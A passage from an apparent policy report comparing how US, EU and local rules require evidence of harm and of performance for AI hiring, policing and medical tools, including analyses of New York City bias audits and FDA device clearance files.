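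They also call disparate-impact law "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers examine automated systems, and argue that the opinion gives employers broad latitude to use untested ones. Burrows has since warned that such systems can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't adequately explain. Such an employer would struggle to show that its tool was job related, though under the opinion it would hardly need to show this.

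### What still binds employers

Federal agencies soon began acting on the opinion. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets rules for federal hiring, removed the guidelines from its regulations on July 31. But OPM kept a requirement that hiring practices be job-related, professionally developed and based on sound job analysis. That requirement applies even if nobody has found a disparity, so the government holds itself to a standard that its lawyers consider too demanding to make private employers prove they meet.

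The Labor Department then rescinded its copy of the guidelines in *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations*, a rule for federal contractors that took effect on October 26. The rule also ended contractors' duty to prepare affirmative action plans based on race and sex, according to the trade publication HR Daily Advisor.

The EEOC's version matters most to private employers, and the commission is repealing it in parts. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, reported that on June 24 the White House's regulatory office renewed the guidelines' record-keeping requirements until June 30, 2029, so employers must keep collecting data on applicants' race, ethnicity and sex. DirectEmployers later reported that on October 16 the commission sent the same office a final rule to rescind the interpretive parts, which contain the validation framework. The National Law Review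 reported that the commission's agenda projected final action in November and an effective date in January 2027. Until a rescission takes effect, the EEOC's guidelines remain in force, as the law firm NT Lakis pointed out after OPM dropped its own references to them.

If the rescission goes ahead on those terms, federal rules will still require employers to keep the records needed for a harm audit, but will no longer set out how to show that a test works. A separate proposal could end the record-keeping requirement too. In July the commission also voted to propose abolishing the annual workforce report that Local Law 144 uses for its race and sex categories, so New York may have to rewrite the law's definitions.

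Federal enforcement has mostly stopped. The EEOC closed its investigations of cases based solely on disparate impact in September 2025. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, gave up such cases in August 2026, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

None of this changes Title VII or binds the courts. Husch Blackwell explains that an Office of Legal Counsel opinion does not amend a statute or override Supreme Court precedent, and that private plaintiffs can still sue. At the second step of a disparate-impact claim, employers must still show job-relatedness, even if no federal agency asks them to. In *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'*, Maurer (2026) consulted experts who advised employers not to abandon their validation studies.

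Four states moved in the opposite direction from federal policy in late 2025 and early 2026 by writing disparate-impact liability into their own rules, according to Allen and Timko's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*. California and New Jersey adopted the Uniform Guidelines, so the validation framework can still apply there after the federal government drops it. New Jersey asks employers for empirical evidence, and an applicant there can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative even if it is not equally effective. New York State's amendment allows people to prove discrimination by its effects. Illinois prohibits employers from using AI in ways that result in discrimination, even if they didn't intend it.

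California also gives employers credit for testing their tools for bias. Allen and Timko call this an affirmative defense, but the regulation treats the testing as relevant evidence, whose weight depends on factors such as its quality and how the employer responded to the results. Either way, an employer has a reason to buy a harm audit before anyone complains, but no similar reason to buy a validity study until a disparity turns up.

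Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required developers of high-risk systems to document how they had evaluated both performance and discrimination, and required employers to include performance metrics in their impact assessments. But the Act's duty of reasonable care was only to protect people from discrimination, so a tool that didn't work would not have breached it as long as the tool didn't discriminate. The legislature postponed the Act's start from February to June 30, 2026, and lawmakers spent that spring negotiating over a narrower replacement.

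### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires performance evidence whether or not anyone has found a disparity. It defines performance as "the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose". The intended purpose is whatever the provider specifies in its instructions, technical documents and sales material, which is close to the idea of a stated job.

The main duties apply to high-risk systems, including software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. The provider must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and state that level and its metrics in the instructions for use. It must test the system against metrics and thresholds it set beforehand, and keep collecting performance data after the sale. It must also examine its data for bias and set out its assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". A provider that took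 this last duty seriously would have to ask whether a supervisor's rating measures good work.

These duties are less strict than they sound. The Act doesn't say what level of accuracy is appropriate for a hiring tool, and the provider assesses its own compliance, with no outside body checking it before sale. The provider could train a model on recruiters' past choices, measure how often the model agrees with them, and declare the result as accuracy. Nothing in the Act requires evidence that employers who use the tool end up with better staff. Public bodies and some private ones must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, but that assessment covers who might be harmed and how to prevent it, not whether the system has benefits.

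The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, amended the EU AI Act to postpone its high-risk duties. They now apply from December 2, 2027, to listed uses such as hiring and law enforcement, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that already have their own safety laws (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The European Commission had proposed a delay because the technical standards that would clarify terms like "appropriate" were not ready.

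The Act's outright bans have applied since February 2025, and two of them relate to performance. One prohibits AI that infers people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Lawmakers adopted this ban partly because they doubted that the technology works. The Act's preamble cites "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of these systems, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and lists limited reliability among their main shortcomings. These doubts were not enough for a general ban. They apply equally to emotion recognition in a shop or a police station, where the Act generally treats it as high-risk instead of banning it. The preamble also says that employers and schools have power over the people they watch and that the systems are intrusive, which helps explain the difference.

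The other ban covers systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The stated reason is the presumption of innocence, under which the authorities should judge people on what they have done. The ban would apply even to a perfectly accurate system. The ban exempts tools that support a human assessment already based on objective facts about a crime. Tools that assess the risk of reoffending without relying solely on profiling are high-risk, so their providers will have to meet the accuracy duty.

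Software that forecasts where crime will happen, rather than who will commit it, generally falls outside the ban. It also isn't on the Act's list of high-risk police uses, because the entries concern individuals and evidence. A European police force could therefore buy a map of predicted burglaries from a vendor that has no duty under the high-risk rules to show that the map is accurate.

### Federal agencies in the United States

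The United States has no general law requiring sellers to prove that an AI product works, though medical devices are an exception. State laws on frontier models deal with catastrophic risk, not usefulness. But the White House's Office of Management and Budget tells federal agencies what to check before they use AI.

The US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-24-10, from March 2024, was unusually explicit about benefits. An agency planning to use AI that could affect people's rights or safety had to state the purpose and expected benefit, and support them with metrics or qualitative analysis. The metrics were meant to cover results the agency could measure after deployment, such as lower costs, shorter waits or less risk to human life. The agency also had to test the system in a realistic setting and have an office that had not built it evaluate the results. If testing did not show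 that the AI would achieve its expected benefits and that the agency could control the risks, the agency was not supposed to use it. For systems affecting people's rights, the agency also had to look for unfair disparities and reduce them.

The Trump administration replaced this memorandum with M-25-21 in April 2025, keeping many of the performance requirements. Agencies must test "high-impact" AI before use in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes, identify its expected benefits and monitor it afterwards. If a vendor won't share its model or data, the agency must test the system another way, such as by sending it queries and studying the answers. Agencies had a year to comply, and their chief AI officers can grant waivers. The impact assessment still covers privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, but M-25-21 dropped the separate instruction to find and reduce unfair disparities.

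In hiring, the administration attacked the rules on validation as well as those on disparity. For its own software, however, it kept the performance test and cut back the harm audit. An agency can still satisfy memorandum M-25-21 with an *expected* benefit, because the memorandum doesn't specifically require a comparison group to measure the actual benefit.

### Police technology

These memoranda cover federal law enforcement but not city police departments, which buy most predictive policing software. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination in programs that receive federal money, including many police departments. The Office of Legal Counsel notes that in December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded parts of its Title VI regulations, on the ground that the law covers only intentional discrimination. The rescinded rules had let the federal government question a forecast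 that led to lopsided patrols, though they had never required a police department to show that its forecasts worked.

The remaining rules are mostly local. About two dozen cities and counties have passed ordinances, many based on a model bill from the American Civil Liberties Union, that require police to get elected officials' approval for surveillance technology. Oakland's is among the more demanding. Before the city acquires a technology, staff must report on its purpose, costs, alternatives and effect on civil liberties, and include any available figures on how effective it has been elsewhere. The council can approve it only after deciding that the benefits outweigh the costs and that no equally effective alternative would do less harm. Each year the police must then supply information, including crime statistics, that helps the public judge whether the technology has achieved its purpose.

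This is a real performance requirement that doesn't depend on a disparity, but the evidence it calls for is weak. If burglaries fall 10 percent after a department buys a forecasting tool, a table of annual crime statistics can't show whether the tool caused the drop or burglaries were falling everywhere. Oakland banned predictive policing instead of relying on reports. San Francisco has a similar reporting requirement, but in 2024 its voters passed a measure that lets the police try a new technology for a year before the city's board of supervisors approves a policy for it.

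Santa Cruz, an early user of predictive policing, banned it in 2020. The council can lift the ban only if peer-reviewed research shows that the technology will protect civil rights and not perpetuate bias. A study showing only that it reduced burglaries would not be enough.

New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology Act (2020) requires the police to publish a policy for each surveillance technology, describing what it can do, how they store and share its data, and any potential disparate impact of the policy. They don't have to report whether the technology helps them solve or prevent crimes. The city's separate law on hiring software also covers disparities but not whether the tools work.

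| Rule | Who must show it | About harm | About performance | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Employer, through an auditor | Selection or scoring rates and impact ratios | Nothing | Within a year before use |
| Title VII under court precedent | Applicant, then employer | Applicant proves disparate impact | Employer proves job-relatedness | After the applicant proves a disparity |
| Title VII as the Justice Department reads it | Mainly the applicant | A specific practice caused the disparity | Applicant proves an alternative is equally effective; employer shows a reasonable purpose | During a lawsuit |
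| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider | Risks to health, safety and rights; bias in data | Appropriate accuracy for the intended purpose | Before sale and afterwards, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| M-25-21 | Federal agency | Effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties | Realistic testing and expected benefit | Before use, then monitoring |
| Oakland's ordinance | City staff and police | Effect on civil liberties | Available evidence of effectiveness, then crime statistics | Before approval, then yearly |
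| New York City's police surveillance law | Police | Potential disparate impact | Nothing | Before use |

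## Published bias audits of hiring tools and interviews with their auditors

Since July 2023, employers covered by New York City's Local Law 144 have had to post summaries of their yearly bias audits online. The city keeps no public collection of these summaries, so Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over 18 months searching careers pages, job descriptions, privacy policies and the auditors' own websites. Some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, so the researchers saved permanent copies. By early November 2024 they had 44 reports by 11 auditors. One report can cover several tools or jobs, and counting each combination separately gave them 116 audits.

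They found audits for only about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies. According to an industry report they cite, more than 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants, though the law doesn't cover all such software.

### What the audits contain

The researchers recorded each audit's number of applicants per group, selection or scoring rates, and impact ratios. They also noted the vendor, auditor, job and type of data where they could find them. They don't mention recording how the selected people later performed at work.

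In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, the minimum under the four-fifths rule. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined. In 41 percent of the sets of results with a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants had a rate less than four-fifths of the rate for white applicants. The other sets showed no clear pattern.

The 53 percent figure sounds worse than it is, because each audit contains many ratios and is counted if even one is low. Gerchick and colleagues summarize an earlier study, *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), which found 386 ratios in 13 distinct reports, or about 30 per report, and 96 percent of those ratios were above 0.8. If each of 30 ratios had an independent 4 percent chance of falling below 0.8, about 70 percent of reports would contain at least one low ratio. Real ratios aren't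 independent, but the calculation shows how a small share of low ratios can affect most reports.

Auditors also calculated the ratios differently. The city's definition divides each group's rate by the rate of the most selected group, so no ratio can be higher than 1. But 54 percent of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, generally because the auditor had used a different comparison group.

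The audited tools include a plagiarism detector and an image analysis tool, both from HackerRank. These tools don't choose people for jobs, and applicants are better off not being selected by them. If a plagiarism detector flags 5 percent of men and 4 percent of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.8, although women are the better-off group. Gerchick and colleagues left these tools out of their analysis of the ratios. An applicant accused of plagiarism would mostly want to know how often the detector is wrong, which the ratio doesn't measure.

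### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

Applicants often decline to give their race or sex, and some employers don't ask. In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor lacked this information for some of the applicants the tool had assessed. In several, it was missing for well over half of them. Auditors have to state how many people they left out, but they don't have to estimate how much leaving them out could change the results.

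Gerchick and colleagues did this themselves. For a group with *a* known applicants, of whom *s* were selected, and *x* applicants of unknown group, the possible selection rates are:

s ÷ (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (a + x)

To find the limits of a group's selection rate, the researchers assume that all the unknown applicants belong to the group. The lower limit is the rate if the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit is the rate if it selected them all. The researchers then divide each limit by the selection rate of the most selected group, which they hold fixed, to get a range for the impact ratio.

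Suppose a tool selects 100 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, and the sex of another 40 applicants is unknown. The published ratio for women is 0.45/0.50 = 0.9, which passes the four-fifths rule. If all 40 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 90/240 = 0.375, and the ratio would be 0.75. If all 40 were women whom the tool selected, the ratio would be 1.08.

If the 40 people who left the question blank divide between men and women in the same way as the other applicants, 20 of them are women. This is a milder assumption than that all 40 are women, which is unlikely.

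| Assumption about the 40 unknown applicants | Lowest ratio for women | Highest ratio for women |
|---|---|---|
| All are women | 0.75 | 1.08 |
| Half are women | 0.82 | 1.00 |

When the researchers assigned all the missing applicants in the real audits to one group, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the milder assumption, 28 percent could have been. Many of the passing results could therefore have been failures. These figures don't estimate how many tools break the four-fifths rule, because both assume the worst case, in which the tool rejected every missing applicant assigned to the group.

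Missing race data is most serious for small groups. If an audit includes five applicants known to be Pacific Islanders and the tool selects two, their selection rate is 40 percent. If the race of another 40 applicants is unknown, the true rate could be anywhere from 4 to 93 percent, because any of them could be Pacific Islanders. New York City also lets auditors leave out impact ratios for groups that make up less than 2 percent of the data, so the ratios for Pacific Islander and Native American applicants are often missing.

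An employer usually knows whether its tool selected the people who didn't give their race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report the selection rate for these people too, which could sometimes narrow the range.

### Scores from a random-number function

An auditor may use "test data" if there is too little data from real hiring for a statistically significant audit. About seven of the 44 reports, or 16 percent, used test data. Another 75 percent used data from real hiring, and the researchers couldn't tell what the remaining 9 percent had used.

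Some of the test data consisted of invented scores, generated with random.uniform, a function in the programming language Python that picks a number from a given range, with every value equally likely. Gerchick and colleagues cite a 2024 audit published by Landed and its auditor, Conductor AI, as an example, but don't report how many audits used random scores.

An audit of this kind does not involve the hiring tool. Random scores usually give an impact ratio close to 1, as in the made-up hiring example, but an audit of small groups can still fail by chance. The ratio would fall below 0.8 about a third of the time with two groups of 50, and less than once in a million tries with two groups of 1,000. An auditor who invents both the applicants and their scores can therefore almost guarantee a pass by inventing enough applicants.

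Because the scores were random, the ratios would have been the same whether Landed's tool was excellent, useless or badly biased. Comparing the scores with job performance would have exposed the problem, because the auditor would have had to match each score to a person who had done the job. Invented applicants would have had no job ratings to compare, and random scores assigned to real people would have correlated with their ratings only by chance.

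New York could stop auditors from ignoring the tool, without requiring a performance test, by making them use scores the tool has produced. This rule would not catch a vendor whose tool scored people at random.

A 2024 audit of HackerRank's image analysis system used test data in which every group had the same selection rate. The equal rates could mean that the system treats everyone alike, or only that someone chose data that would produce them.

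Companies have described their audits in confident terms. One auditor's dashboard used green to mean "clear" and showed green for every result, although the audit relied entirely on test data. A vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything. A job seeker who reads that a hiring tool has passed an independent audit could easily assume that someone has checked whether it works.

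### How little the audits reveal about the tools

A reader may learn little about an employer from the audit it posts, even if the audit is based on real scores. The city lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and an employer can rely on a pooled audit that includes little or none of its own data. Gerchick and colleagues noticed identical results in audits posted by different companies, and they think JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably all posted results from the same analyses of HireVue's tools. This may be legal, but a reader can't tell how the tool affected applicants to any one of these companies.

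Pooling would be an even bigger problem in a performance test, because a tool can be valid for one job and not for another. The titles of two of the HireVue audits refer to "Agreeableness" and "Emotional Stability", both "for All Jobs". Agreeableness may help a flight attendant more than it helps an accountant. In 62 percent of the audits, the researchers couldn't identify what job employers were using the tool for, so readers of those audits couldn't even begin to check whether the tool suits the job.

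For tools that give scores, auditors report how many people in each group scored above the median. Employers set their own cut-offs, which may be much higher. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 14 of those are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 6/14, or 0.43. The audit's figure, though correct for the median, would be badly misleading about who got an interview.

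Tools are also hard to follow over time. In 86 percent of the audits, the researchers couldn't find when the employer had started using the tool. Audits often lacked the tool's version number, so a change in the ratios from one year to the next could mean that the vendor had altered the tool or that different people had applied. The researchers found 2024 successors to 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of the successors appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier reports.

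These documents can't establish whether the tools are good at picking workers, because a vendor or employer may have a sound validity study that it has never published. They also can't show how closely recruiters follow a tool's scores. Hiring often involves several tools and several people, so even a perfect audit of one tool would only partly explain who gets hired.

### Null compliance

About five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators act as job seekers and check the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5 percent) and notices to candidates from 13 (3 percent).

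The other 95 percent were not necessarily breaking the law, which covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgment. Under the city's rules, a tool does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors. If two employers used the same software for the same job, and only one gave the score more weight than any other criterion, only that employer would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of a tool, and job seekers have no formal way to challenge the decision.

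Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that outsiders who find nothing posted by an employer can't tell whether it is breaking the law. The employer might not use such a tool, might never have heard of the law, might have decided that its tool is exempt, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have commissioned an audit and then withheld the results, or posted them where the students didn't look. An employer with no notice online may still be complying, because it can send the notice to candidates by email or post.

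An employer whose audit has a poor result has good reason not to publish it. The law's penalties accrue daily, up to a theoretical maximum that Wright and colleagues calculate at $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published audit might help someone bring one. The published audits therefore probably look better than audits of a random sample of hiring tools would. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may explain why nearly all the ratios they found were above 0.8.

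The students' figures can't show how many employers use untested tools, because New York has no list of the tools in use.

### The Comptroller's audit of the enforcing agency

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has the legal authority that outside researchers lack. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

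The department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Both write for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts bias audits and produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. The department took its list of 32 companies from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, so it relied on outside researchers to find audits that it could have required employers to submit.

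DLA Piper reports that the department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when deciding whether companies had broken the law. This could explain much of the gap between one violation and 17. But the Comptroller called the 17 *potential* violations, and some might prove lawful if investigated.

The department had relied mainly on complaints, and it received only two about these tools during the period, according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by calling the city's 311 helpline, and 75 percent of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Even a helpline that worked properly might not have brought in many complaints, since applicants rarely know what software has assessed them or how much weight the employer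 gave it.

In its reply, the department said it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to review bias audits more thoroughly and to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations that didn't depend on complaints, or to investigate all 17 potential violations.

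The department has since become more assertive. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert to its clients, describes a new commissioner, a larger budget and a new Research and Analytics Division. The alert lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. No penalty under Local Law 144 appears to have become public. In May 2026, Hoodline reported on a City Council bill for an office that would take complaints online and recommend enforcement actions.

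Stricter enforcement would produce more and better bias audits but not evidence of validity, because employers aren't required to provide it.

The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how the city's algorithmic tools affect its employees, including in hiring. The wording is broad enough for the city to check whether the tools have led it to hire better staff, but the law does not require this.

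### Why auditors leave performance out

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts during the law's first six months. Most of the auditors liked the idea behind the law but didn't think it worked well. One described it as a first attempt that was bound to turn out badly but had to come before later ones.

None of the people quoted discusses whether the tools predict job performance, so the interviews offer only indirect evidence of why the audits don't cover it. The main reason is probably that the law requires auditors to calculate only certain rates and ratios. An auditor who wanted to do more would have to persuade a client to pay for it. Several of the interviewees' clients were unsure about paying even for the required audit, and one auditor said the "first hurdle" was being asked whether it was a good use of resources. Clients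 like these are unlikely to pay for a validity study that the law doesn't require.

An employer has its own reason to test whether a hiring tool works, since it loses money if the tool turns away good workers. But it may believe the vendor has already tested this, or it may value the tool mainly for saving recruiters' time.

Even a client willing to test whether its hiring tool works would have trouble getting the data. The law places its duties on employers, but vendors often hold the data. One auditor called getting vendors to cooperate one of the biggest obstacles and said they had to be "kind of aggressive" to get what the audit needed. Others said confidentiality agreements between clients and vendors blocked their access. A performance test would also require the employer's ratings of the people it hired.

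Some employers couldn't supply even basic information about applicants. One client had no data on gender and assumed that half its applicants were women, as in the national population. Auditors also said that some in the field were guessing applicants' race and gender from their names, which the city prohibits. Other clients had deliberately not recorded gender or ethnicity and took this as proof that they couldn't be biased. Auditors who lack this basic information will struggle to find out which applicants would have done the job well.

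The auditors also disagreed about their role. Some thought independence meant giving a grade and no advice. Others offered guidance on reducing bias, or argued they had to work closely with clients to get good data. A validity study needs that kind of cooperation, because someone has to decide with the employer what counts as good work. Auditors with a strict view of independence might regard such cooperation as consulting.

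Several interviewees already sold broader services, including data governance, ethics training and advice on complying with other laws. Two said this work paid better than helping clients with the audit alone. Some published reports also go well beyond the required ratios and assess how a company governs its use of AI. So there is a market for wider audits, but the extra services Groves and colleagues describe mostly concern responsible conduct and don't include testing whether a tool works.

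Some auditors wanted the law to require more. One argued that a mandatory measure should suit the purpose it is used for, and others thought that publishing audits and notices did too little to help applicants decide whether to apply. Gerchick and colleagues report that firms that often conduct these audits have also proposed changes to the requirements, and they cite a proposal for audits that end in a definite verdict, as financial audits do.

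Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations for future audit laws. They want a public repository, permanent copies of old audits and a standard format. They want auditors to cover more protected groups, get better access to the tools, analyze missing data, explain how they pooled their data and use the employers' actual cut-offs. They also call for clear guidelines for verdicts, disclosure of who at the company is responsible, and proper enforcement. Nearly all of these changes would improve how bias is measured or make the results easier to find. The researchers do not recommend asking vendors or employers for evidence that their tools predict performance at work.

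Some of these changes would still make a performance test easier, because an outside tester needs access to the tool and needs to know its version and the cut-off an employer uses. Groves and colleagues recommend that future laws also place audit duties on vendors, which would help testers get the tool's scores. A law would have to require employers to share the job ratings for testers to get those as well.

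## Medical AI clearance: the legal standard, the files and later recalls

Drug companies in the United States must test a new drug on people and show that it works before they can sell it. New York doesn't require this kind of evidence for hiring tools. The drug requirement has been law only since 1962. From 1938 until then, the government checked new drugs for harm but largely left doctors and patients to find out whether the drugs worked.

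### From safe drugs to effective drugs

In 1937 an American company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and more than 100 people died. No law had required the company to test the mixture. Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it, but not that it worked. If the FDA went to court over a false label, the government had to prove that the drug didn't work.

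Even then, the FDA sometimes considered effectiveness, though the law did not clearly require it, because safety was hard to judge separately from benefit. For example, a reviewer could hardly evaluate a toxic drug for a fatal infection without asking whether it worked.

Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on drug prices in 1959, but doctors also testified that companies were promoting drugs on little or no evidence, which meant that some patients were paying high prices for drugs that did not work. Kefauver's bill was struggling until the summer of 1962, when Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold abroad, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. It had never gone on sale in the United States because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better safety data. The scandal led Congress to pass the bill, which required proof of efficacy, even though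 thalidomide worked as a sedative and the existing safety rule had kept it off the market. Since then, companies have had to provide "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled investigations.

The new standard also covered drugs that had reached the market since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. Expert panels from the National Academy of Sciences reviewed them at the FDA's request. By 1984 the FDA had classed 2,225 of 3,443 products as effective and 1,051 as not effective, with 167 still undecided. About a third of the products with a verdict had therefore passed a safety check but failed the later test of effectiveness. "Not effective" often meant that nobody had produced good enough evidence, and some of those drugs may have helped people. Even so, the review is a rare measure of how many products pass a safety check without good evidence that they work.

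### Three routes for devices

Congress brought medical devices under a similar law in 1976. The law sorts devices by risk, since a pacemaker needs more testing than a tongue depressor. The evidence of effectiveness required depends on the route a device takes to market. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted the entries for each route on the FDA's public list of AI devices.

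| Route | Devices | What the maker must show | AI entries, 1995 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | High risk | The device itself is safe and effective | 21 |
| De Novo | New kinds of device with low to moderate risk | The device is safe and effective under controls the FDA sets for its type | 40 |
| 510(k) clearance | Similar to a device already on the market | Substantial equivalence to that device | 1,553 |

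Premarket approval comes closest to the drug standard. FDA regulations define an effective device as one that will give clinically significant results in a significant portion of the people it is meant for. Makers usually need clinical studies to show this.

The 510(k) route accounts for 96 percent of the AI entries. The maker picks an existing device, called the predicate, and shows that the new one has the same intended use. If the technology differs, the maker must also show that the differences raise no new kinds of question about safety or effectiveness, and that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The Supreme Court remarked in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that this process concerns "equivalence, not safety". The maker likewise has to prove effectiveness only by comparison with the predicate.

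A cleared device can then serve as the predicate for the next one. Alshahrani found that 22 of the 40 De Novo decisions created device types under which the FDA later granted 181 clearances. In 2023 research that Alshahrani cites, Muehlematter and colleagues traced the chains of predicates behind cleared AI devices and found that many began with devices that had no AI.

Quality can decline along a chain like this. Suppose the first device finds 92 percent of brain bleeds, and regulators accept each successor as equivalent if its detection rate is no more than two percentage points below its predicate's. After five rounds, a device that finds 82 percent could be on sale. The FDA can prevent this by setting a fixed minimum for a type of device.

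A minimum level of accuracy doesn't ensure that anyone at any point in the chain has shown that patients do better. If the first device reached the market because it read stored scans correctly, its successors only have to match it at reading scans. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI that measures plaque in the heart's arteries, points out that clearance also doesn't establish that two devices on the market would give comparable measurements, since each has only had to resemble its predicate.

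### One device's file

BriefCase, from the Israeli company Aidoc, checks CT scans for bleeding inside the skull. When it finds signs of a bleed, it alerts a radiologist, who can open that scan ahead of others. The FDA cleared it in 2018. Its predicate was Viz.ai's ContaCT, which checks for blocked arteries in the brain and which the FDA had authorized through the De Novo route a few months earlier. The conditions are different, but both products alert a specialist to an urgent scan without making the diagnosis, so the FDA could treat their intended use as the same.

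According to the public summary, Aidoc tested BriefCase on 198 stored scans from three hospitals or clinics, two of them in the United States. About half of the scans showed bleeding, and Aidoc treated radiologists' readings as the correct answers. BriefCase flagged 93.6 percent of the scans with bleeding and correctly left 92.3 percent of the others unflagged. Aidoc had set a goal of 80 percent for each.

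The test had a stated job for the tool, an independent measure of how well the tool did it, and a threshold fixed in advance. No published bias audit of a hiring tool contains anything like this. But the test used stored scans in which bleeding was far more common than it would be in many hospitals. At these error rates, 92 percent of the tool's alerts are correct when half the patients have a bleed, but only 57 percent are correct when one patient in ten does. A false alarm from a triage tool may take up only a few minutes of a radiologist's time, so this many false alarms could be acceptable, but that can't be judged from the accuracy figures alone.

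The tool is also supposed to get urgent patients seen sooner. Viz.ai partly tested this for ContaCT by comparing how long the software took to send an alert with how long it took for a specialist to hear about the patient in ordinary practice. The software took about 7 minutes on average, and ordinary practice took about 59. Neither company had to show that patients started treatment earlier or were more likely to survive. Researchers have since run randomised trials of some medical AI tools, but a maker can usually get clearance without one.

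### What the rest of the files contain

Several research groups have read large numbers of these files. Chouffani El Fassi, Abdullah and colleagues looked for published clinical validation of 521 AI devices and found none for 226, or 43 percent (*Not All AI Health Tools with Regulatory Authorization Are Clinically Validated*, *Nature Medicine*, 2024). Makers had tested 144 devices on past data and 148 on new patients, and only 22 in randomised trials.

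In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) examined the public files of 903 devices. About half of the files reported a clinical performance study, and another quarter explicitly stated that the maker had not done one. Most of the studies used past data, and only 2 percent were randomised trials.

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched for registered trials of every AI device on the market by December 2025 and found them for 34 devices, or 2.5 percent. Most of these trials had fewer than 500 participants, and industry sponsored 32. In 28 trials, the main measure was diagnostic accuracy or some other stand-in for patients' health. Three measured a process, such as how efficiently staff worked. The remaining three measured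 something that matters directly to patients, such as death or serious illness.

The paper's title overstates what its method can show. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials mainly through registration numbers on the FDA's summary pages, where a trial that began after clearance would usually not appear. They linked only 3 of 1,059 radiology devices to a trial, but the number tested on patient outcomes is almost certainly higher. They also accept that missing public evidence doesn't prove the FDA was careless, since the agency holds information that it doesn't publish. Hospitals can't use that unpublished information, however.

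None of these researchers found that makers had skipped testing altogether. A maker whose file reports no clinical study may still have tested the software on simulated images or checked its measurements against known values. There is less evidence about how the software affects patients than about how the software itself performs.

Medical AI often lacks a harm audit too. Windecker and colleagues found results by sex in less than a third of the clinical studies and results by age in a quarter. Abulibdeh and colleagues identified 34 registered trials, of which nine reported results for any subgroup and three reported them by race or ethnicity. A hospital might therefore know how accurate its scan-reading AI is on average but not whether it is less accurate for women. Employers have the opposite gap under New York's bias audits, which don't test whether a hiring tool works.

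### What recalls can show

If thin evidence lets faulty devices onto the market, their problems should show up later, and comparing recalls is one way to check. The FDA uses the word "recall" both when a company takes a product off the market and when it corrects a device that customers keep using.

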